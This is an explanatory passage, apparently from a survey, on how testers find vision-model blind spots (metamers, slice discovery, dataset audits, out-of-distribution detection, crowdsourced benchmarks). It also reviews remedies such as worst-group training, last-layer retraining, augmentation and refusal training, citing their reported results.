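A tester can look for physically different images that a model processes as equivalent, rather than wait for errors. *MAME*, a paper on finding such images with human feedback, calls them metamers.

A layer that only averages two neighbouring pixels shows how a tester can make a metamer. Suppose the original pixels have values of 9 and 1, so their average is 5. The tester starts with random values, say 2 and 4, and repeatedly adjusts them to bring their average closer to 5. Both pixels affect the average equally, so they rise by the same amount and end at 4 and 6. The layer's output now matches its output for the original, but the second pixel is brighter instead of the first. Later layers cannot recover this difference, because they receive only the average.

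Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this with whole networks. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced in one layer of a network. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they used gradient descent to change the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activity in that layer. They accepted the resulting image, called a metamer, only if its activity matched the photograph's much more closely than random pairs of training images matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. In each experiment, about 20 people then sorted the images into 16 categories.

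The researchers tested ten vision networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. People recognised metamers from later layers less accurately, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still labelled these images as accurately as the original photographs. Two speech recognition networks gave similar results, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

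Networks trained to rely more on shape had equally unrecognisable metamers, so texture bias does not explain the result. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images with tiny changes chosen to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the network did. How well other networks recognised a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did. This suggests that each network discards some information that the task does not require it to discard.

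Testers can use the method without suspecting a particular blind spot, but its results are hard to use. If a network labels a patch of noise "elephant", it isn't using something people rely on, but the noise doesn't show which real photographs the network will get wrong.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made metamers that people can recognise. They built a network that turns each image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the exact image. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet categories, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

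This classifier was reasonably accurate for its time, mislabelling 29.5% of ImageNet test images compared with 28.7% for VGG-19. Its unusual design does not explain the effect, because adjusting pixels produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

Any classifier gives many different images the same scores, but this one fails because those images include clear pictures of the wrong object. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the standard loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that bears on it. They had to construct these images number by number, so the experiment doesn't show how often a camera would produce one.

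In the 2024 paper *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Shengbang Tong and colleagues searched real photographs for pairs that looked similar to one encoder but not to another. They compared CLIP, which many vision-language models used, with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Each encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and they measured the similarity of two images by comparing the directions of their lists, where 1 means the same direction. They looked for pairs that scored above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, then found the visible difference in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as which way an animal was facing.

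The finished test had 150 pairs, and a model passed a pair only if it answered correctly for both images. People passed 95.7% of the pairs. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, passed 38.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

These pairs are more useful to a developer than noise because they show an identifiable difference between ordinary photographs. But a similarity of 0.95 doesn't prove that CLIP lost the difference, since a few of the numbers in its encoding may still record it. The search also misses any difference that both encoders fail to register.

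### Grouping the errors

Slice discovery software looks for possible blind spots by running a model on labelled images and grouping those with similar encoder outputs and similar errors. To describe a group in words, it can use an encoder trained on both images and text to pick the phrase whose encoding is closest to the group's.

The groups don't have to be very accurate. In the fog example, suppose one group contains 150 of the 200 foggy images and 100 clear ones. The model is wrong on about 120 of these foggy images and three or four of the clear ones, so the group's error rate is about 49%, compared with 5% overall.

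In 2022, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, a method for finding slices, which are groups of inputs on which a model does badly. They tested it in 1,235 settings they had created, each with a known slice. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the slice's exact name in 35% of the settings. A model may therefore still have a serious weakness even if Domino finds none.

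Some later methods have a vision-language model describe each group, which allows longer descriptions but doesn't make them correct. A tester should collect new images that fit the description and measure the error rate again, also because chance alone can make a group look suspicious. With an overall error rate of 5%, a random group of 20 images contains at least three errors about 7.5% of the time. Among 100 such groups, about seven or eight would appear to have at least three times the normal error rate.

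The encoder also limits what slice discovery can find. If the encoder gives X-rays with and without a chest drain almost the same numbers, the software has no basis for separating them. The method also can't find weaknesses on kinds of images that are missing from the test set, or mistakes by the model that also appear in the labels.

### Auditing the data before training

A tester can also look for likely shortcuts before a model exists to test. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced an audit called G-AUDIT, which gives every recorded attribute of the data two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can read the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

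If A is the attribute and Y the label, utility is based on

H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of skin photographs, and 80% of one clinic's photographs and 20% of the other's show malignant lesions. Without knowing the clinic, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for chance and for the number of categories.

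To assess detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image and measure how much its predictions reveal about the true value. If melanoma is more common in older patients, a network could guess age from signs of melanoma. To rule out this indirect route when a disease affects how the image looks, the researchers train separate networks on images with and without the disease.

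Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, each labeled malignant or benign. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
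| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, image height and image width ranked highest, and none of them describes the patient. The network could read the original height and width even though software had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. These attributes probably stand in for the camera type or the clinic, which leave other traces in the image.

To estimate how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark that a network could always detect, with about the same utility as the real attributes, and trained classifiers on the marked images. When they reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because real cues are harder to detect and rarely reverse completely. A probe could read the year almost perfectly from a trained classifier, but the experiment doesn't show that skin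 classifiers rely on it.

An expert still has to interpret the ranking. Age, for example, affects the risk of skin cancer, so a classifier may be right to use it. A low utility can also be falsely reassuring. Skin colour has a utility of zero here, meaning it doesn't help predict the label, but a classifier could still do badly on dark skin if the collection contains few examples of it.

The audit that Drenkow and colleagues propose can detect a cue such as a chest drain only if the dataset records which patients have one. They write that the detection would be automatic, but in the collapsed-lung study a radiologist had to add the drain information by hand. An audit that scores attributes one at a time can also miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination, as in the XOR problem.

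The forerunner of this audit, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts in tests involving hundreds of trained models. Other researchers have used measurements of bias to predict how accurate a model will be on outside data. In 13 clinical datasets covering 207,487 patients, *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* found that standard evaluation overestimated this accuracy by 20% on average. The paper attributes the error to hidden bias in how hospitals acquired the data. Its estimates, which accounted for this bias, came within 4% of the measured accuracy on average.

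### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Even a thoroughly tested model will receive inputs that nobody planned for. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag these inputs so that a person can check the model's answers. One common method, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far a network's activity for a new image lies from its usual activity on training images, relative to how much that activity normally varies.

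If the activity varies in two independent directions, the squared score is

D² = (d₁/σ₁)² + (d₂/σ₂)²

where d₁ and d₂ are the new image's distances from the average, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical distances in training. Suppose σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 1. An image that lies 10 units away in the first direction gets a squared score of 1, while one that lies only 3 units away in the second gets 9. This makes sense if the first direction is something harmless, such as lighting, but it also means that the method discounts large changes in any direction that varied a lot in training.

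*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to the usual assumption that inputs are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors would flag photographs that contained ink or charts. According to their slides for the CVPR computer vision conference, a ResNet-18's diagnostic accuracy was 90.8% on familiar images but 74.3% on out-of-distribution ones, so flagging the latter would identify images on which its diagnoses were less reliable.

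The lesions were reddish brown on average. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUC for detecting red ink was 31.5% higher than for black ink. The AUC was 0.770 for red ink and 0.636 for black, purple and green ink combined. The effect is named after the gorilla experiment, in which viewers who followed the team in black were more likely to notice the black gorilla.

Even red ink often escaped detection. A threshold that accepted 80% of ordinary photographs also accepted 54% of photographs with red ink and 64% of those with other inks.

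### How general is the colour effect?

Anthony and colleagues labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the ink or chart. They tested 40 detection methods, with 3,795 settings in total, on seven benchmarks and three network designs. Most methods did worse when the unexpected object was a different colour from the thing the network was trained to examine.

The size of the effect is less certain. Only 22 photographs contained red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. The gap was far smaller on colour charts, which provided much more data. The Mahalanobis score's AUC was 0.967 for red, orange and yellow charts and 0.954 for the other colours. One industrial benchmark adds little evidence because it had only eight images of each ink colour, and both colours differed about equally from the colour of the metal nuts.

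Controlled experiments are better evidence that colour or brightness matters. In one, the researchers recoloured the charts without changing their texture. Turning the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUC from 0.967 to 0.938, while giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the score detected dark squares better. The object the network learned to examine therefore affects which unfamiliar objects the detector flags.

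On the real skin photographs, methods that use activity inside the network lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUC when the colour was dissimilar. Methods based mainly on the network's output lost only 1.5 points, but many of them performed poorly even when the colour was similar. On the colour charts, most of them had an AUC below 0.66 for similar colours, compared with 0.5 for guessing. One method, which uses an image generator to reconstruct each photograph and measures the error, showed no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. It took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Mahalanobis score.

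The results also depend on the settings, including which layer is used. The researchers reported the best setting for each type of object, but at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. A hospital has to choose its settings before it knows what will appear in its photographs, so its results may be worse.

To find the cause, Anthony and colleagues split the network's activity into independent directions. They measured how much the activity varied along each direction in training and how well each direction separated objects with similar and dissimilar colours. In the layer they examined, the two measures had a correlation of 0.47, so colour differences tended to lie in high-variance directions. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to those directions, as it did to the first direction in the example above. This explains why a large change in colour may not trigger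 an alarm, but it doesn't fully explain why red ink triggers a stronger one.

The researchers then removed the five directions that best separated the colours of the charts and tested the detectors on ink. The table gives the AUC for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other inks, before | Other inks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.758 |
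| FeatureNorm | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.529 | 0.745 |
| XOOD-M | 0.808 | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.610 |

The first two detectors improved greatly on the other inks without getting worse on red, but XOOD-M got worse on both. Removing more directions can destroy useful information. With ten removed, the Mahalanobis score fell to 0.537 for red ink and 0.594 for the others. Randomly varying the colours during training was less dependable, and the strongest variation lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 percentage points.

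This repair works only if someone knows that colour is the problem and has labelled examples. Anthony and colleagues also left out detectors based on large pretrained models such as CLIP, which had probably been trained on these public images or similar ones.

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss many shortcuts, because the inputs that expose them can look ordinary. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs misses a collapsed lung when the X-ray shows no drain, though nothing in the image is unfamiliar.

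### Asking people to break the model

Testers can search for failures without access to a model's internal activity or training data. They can compare the model's answers to open and narrow instructions, or try questions they expect it to fail. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected such questions from students on a graduate AI course. Each student proposed five that seemed easy for people but that leading models failed around October 2025.

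The researchers started with about 287 questions. They removed duplicates, questions too hard for people and questions that models solved easily, which left 235. Only 43 of these, about 18%, ask for a text answer about an image. For example, one asks for the marked words in a word-search puzzle, and another asks for the shortest route through a network of arrows. The other 192 involve only text or ask the model to generate an image.

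The table shows average accuracy on the 43 image questions over four attempts.

| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 |

Counting objects in images was a shared weakness. The best model got 57% of the 21 counting questions right, and many got only 30% to 40%. On six questions about recognising attributes and patterns, the best score was 42%. With so few questions, even the 8-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Stronger models have also come out since.

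The method of collection makes the scores hard to interpret. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a student who tries it once has an even chance of seeing the model fail, and the question may then enter the collection. When researchers test the same model again, it will seem to have improved. Newer models did much better than those of 2025, but this effect may explain some of the gain. The students also aimed their questions at two particular models, so the collection may miss weaknesses that only other models have. Santelmo and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the final questions.

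Volunteers are good at finding failures that look absurd to a person, such as miscounting a row of objects. They are unlikely to discover that a model relies on JPEG compression or a camera's noise pattern, because people can't see these features and don't think to ask about them.

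## Can blind spots be reduced?

Once testers find a blind spot, developers can try to train it away, but collecting more of the same data may not help. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that developers need extra information, such as labels for the rare cases or edited copies of the images. The remedies differ in what they add and which part of the system they change.

### Training for the worst-off group

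Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a rare group of images contributes very little. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups and minimised the loss of whichever group was worst off:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g.

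Suppose a rare group makes up 1% of the images. One network has a loss of 2.0 on that group and 0.1 on the rest, and another has 0.5 and 0.15. The first has the lower average loss (0.119 against 0.154), so ordinary training favours it. Worst-group training favours the second, because its highest group loss is lower (0.5 against 2.0).

The main test used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training got 97.3% of test images right on average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

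Changing the objective was not enough, because once a large network has memorised the exceptions, even the worst group's training loss is close to zero. On identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. Stopping training early prevented the memorising, and the worst-group objective then raised that group's accuracy to 88.3% on hair colour and 86.0% on Waterbirds. With the ordinary objective, early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%.

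The method lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 93.2%. It also requires someone who knows the shortcut to sort the training images into groups.

### Retraining the last layer

An image classifier that relies on the background to identify birds may still encode the bird itself. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by showing a trained ResNet-50 the birds from the Waterbirds test set on plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, up from 73.8% with the original backgrounds. For a network trained only on images where the background matched the bird type, removing the backgrounds raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

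They therefore kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with the same number from each group. In their main comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Only the small set needs group labels, and the training takes very little compute.

Retraining a network's last layer can only reweight features the network already computes. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with the original textures removed, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training a whole network on such pictures gave a shape bias of 81.4%.

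Retraining only the last layer fails if the network never learned the intended feature. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted cues, such as a colour tint, each matching the label 95% of the time. Retraining the last layer on copies of the images with the cues randomised brought worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

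Alavi also compared the two methods on six image collections, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. One collection adds a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Another, UrbanCars, tests whether a model can classify cars as urban or country. The background and a second object in the image each match the correct label in 95% of training images, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026). Spawrious ties categories to backgrounds, either one to one or in more complex combinations. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage.

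| Collection | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 86.3 | 92.2 |
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 80.5 | 86.9 |
| Hair colour | 44.8 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one to one | 55.1 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| Spawrious, many to many | 34.1 | 40.2 | 44.1 |

Both methods helped on every collection, but on the last one the worst group was still wrong more than half the time.

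### Changing the training images

Developers can also break the link between a cue and the label by editing the images, for example by pasting a bird onto a random background and keeping its label. Alavi randomised both the background and the watermark in the watermarked version of Waterbirds, which raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2% without group labels.

Those edits were exact because the images were assembled from separate parts. When an image generator made the edits, accuracy reached only 78.9%. Other models checked the generator's edits, but in tests on the assembled images, only 14% to 43% of the edits they accepted changed the background to the other type.

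A few bad edits can undo much of the benefit. Alavi randomised the backgrounds but not the watermarks, and in 5% of the images replaced the bird with one of the other type without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In those images the bird contradicts the label but the watermark usually still matches it, so training shifts the network towards relying on the watermark.

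Attribution-guided augmentation doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using their search for decisive regions during training. The software uses blurring and average colours to weaken the regions it finds, keeps only the altered images that the model still labels correctly, and adds them to the training data with their original labels. A model that recognises swans only by their heads then has to learn from the necks and wings too.

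With a CLIP encoder, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, and accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions rose from 31.6% to 49.7%. The encoder stayed fixed, so the gain came from using its features differently. A ResNet-101 improved only from 36.8% to 38.4% on the renditions and did not improve on ImageNet. Training took 1.54 times as long.

Most of CLIP's gain on the renditions came from how the software filled the regions. An earlier version, which used the same search to choose regions but not the final filling method, reached only 34.8%. Filling random regions in the same way would show how much the search contributes.

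### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed on UrbanCars and ImageNet that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. Alavi saw a similar pattern on UrbanCars with a method that gives extra weight to images a first network got wrong. The method closed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 percentage points.

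Accuracy can fall this way even if the network gives the second shortcut no more weight than before. Suppose a network gives the bird 2 points, the background 1.5 and the watermark 3. Each cue adds its points to the correct label's score if it indicates that label and subtracts them if it doesn't. The network answers correctly when the total is positive.

| Misleading cues | Score at first | Score once the network ignores the background |
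|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5 |
| Background | 3.5 | 5 |
| Watermark | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both | −2.5 | −1 |

The model now misclassifies images with a misleading watermark that it used to get right, because the background no longer helps the bird outweigh the watermark. The lowest score still improves, from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proved that in a simplified linear model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy for particular groups.

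The same thing happened with the bird photographs. Randomising only the backgrounds lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and randomising only the watermarks lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. In a harder test with eight planted shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading.

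A developer who tests only whether the shortcut was fixed would miss these losses. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that evaluations mostly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, which doesn't show that it uses relevant features instead.

### Guiding a robot's attention

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, tried to keep robot policies from relying on the surroundings. They trained a small network to take a camera image and an instruction and produce a mask, which scores each pixel from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant). The mask covers the robot and the objects it needs. While a policy learns a new task, its loss is

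action loss + λ‖a − m‖²

where a is the policy's average attention to each part of the image, m is the mask, and both add up to 1. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. If the two terms pull the weights in opposing directions, the software removes the conflicting part of the attention term's pull. After training, the policy runs on the full camera image without the mask.

The researchers tested four policies (SmolVLA, OpenVLA, π0.5 and Motus) on eight simulated tasks, with three to five irrelevant objects scattered on the table. Success rates rose for every policy on every task. The average for π0.5 rose from 41% to 71%. On a real robot arm with distractions present, π0.5 averaged 27% across five tasks when trained normally and 53% when trained with the masks. Without distractions, its average rose from 60% to 69%. Each real-world figure combines 150 attempts, 30 per task.

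The policy's attention also came to match human-drawn masks far better, but this is weak evidence compared with the success rates, because the training rewarded that match.

If developers applied the mask to the camera image itself, they would replace a learned shortcut with a bottleneck. The mask could then hide an emergency along with the clutter: a hand reaching into the workspace would disappear from the image, much as the car-racing agent's controller never received the patches the agent discarded.

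Sun and colleagues avoid that hard limit because their policy still receives the whole image, but the training penalises attention to anything outside the mask. People mark the relevant objects in one frame and software carries the marks through the rest of the video, so an object that enters later would normally stay unmarked. Every object added in the tests was irrelevant, so ignoring it was always correct. The results therefore don't show whether the policy ignores only clutter or anything unexpected. Putting an obstacle in the arm's path would test this.

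### Teaching a model to decline

Vision-language models that describe missing images need training examples that they should decline to answer. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues first trained the connector between encoder and language model to match questions with the right images. They then trained the language model on 3,000 questions, pairing each separately with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and one from an unrelated field. The model had to answer when given the right image and decline in the other three cases.

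They applied this to ten models, some more than once with different random seeds. The share of unusable images that the models answered as if they were valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with a blank image | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Answered with an unrelated image | 23.7 | 3.5 |
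| Answered with a wrong image from the same field | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Failed to answer with the correct image | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The method helped least with the errors in the third row, which include the most realistic hospital error, an X-ray of the wrong patient. The last row shows the method's drawback, which varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between runs. In one run, InternVL3-8B failed to answer 44.3% of valid questions.

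The mismatched images mattered more than practice at refusing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave unsupported answers 77.3% of the time after it was instead trained to decline unanswerable questions about valid images, compared with 6.1% after training on all four kinds of image. Randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

The models' tendency to decline to answer when an image was useless carried over to new material. Models trained without one of the ten subject areas did almost as well on that area as models trained on all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. But the training apparently didn't teach models to read useful images more carefully, since accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what an image shows, only rose from 56.2% to 56.7%.

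### Learning from a clearer view

Self-distillation targets that second problem. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both start as the same model, but the teacher receives extra information. In *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher gets an enlarged crop of the detail that determines the answer, while the student gets the whole image and must find the detail itself. The crops are needed only during training, but someone has to mark where the detail is in each training image.

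*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that a student model can copy its teacher's answers without using the same evidence. It proposes training the student on pairs of images that share a scene and a question but have different correct answers, much like the normal and three-legged ostriches. The student learns to change its answer between the two images as the teacher does.

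*Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding* (2026) uses a similar comparison. It measures how much the student's prediction changes when the relevant part of the image is masked to decide how much weight to give the teacher's corrections. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters trained this way consistently did better on tests of fine detail than models trained with other methods. But if the student's encoder doesn't capture the detail, training the student to match the teacher could encourage guessing.

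Singh, He and Linzen (2026) used self-distillation for a different purpose in *A Failure of Imagination*, to help a model reason about shapes without an image. The teacher, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received a picture of rectangles and trapeziums, while the student received only the code that draws it and learned to reproduce the teacher's internal activity. After training on at most four shapes, the student usually counted shapes from code better than the original model, even when there were eight. This training doesn't make a model use an image it has been given. If some invented images arise because a model forms an internal picture from the words, it might make them more common.

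### Matching remedies to failures

The loading-bay example described four possible failures: information about the cable never reaches the system, or the system fails to encode it, use it, or report it. The table shows which of these failures each remedy can address and how far researchers have tested the remedy beyond its original setting.

| Remedy | Failure it can address | Wider tests |
|---|---|---|
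| Worst-group training | Not encoded or not used | Helped on UrbanCars and Spawrious, with new group labels |
| New last layer | Not used | Helped on ImageNet and UrbanCars; failed when the network had not learned the intended feature |
| Edited training images | Not encoded or not used | Generated edits helped on Spawrious but not on hair colour |
| Attribution-guided augmentation | Not encoded or not used | Helped on artwork, sketches and noisy photographs |
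| Attention masks for robots | Not used | Helped with added clutter; no test with a relevant surprise |
| Training to decline | Never entered, which the model learns to report | Helped on new subjects and MMStar, not on HallusionBench |
| Self-distillation | Not used | Singh and colleagues tested more shapes, but only on the same counting task |

Most of these methods don't address two of the failures. If software shrinks an image until the cable disappears, agents that crop and enlarge the original can recover it, but retraining the classifier can't. If a model detects the cable but omits it from the description, asking a more open question or having a second model check for omissions is a more direct remedy.

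In the UrbanCars and Spawrious tests, researchers retrained the networks for each dataset, so the results show that a developer can apply the method again to a known problem. The tests on artwork and MMStar are more demanding because the models had finished training before researchers tested them on the new material.
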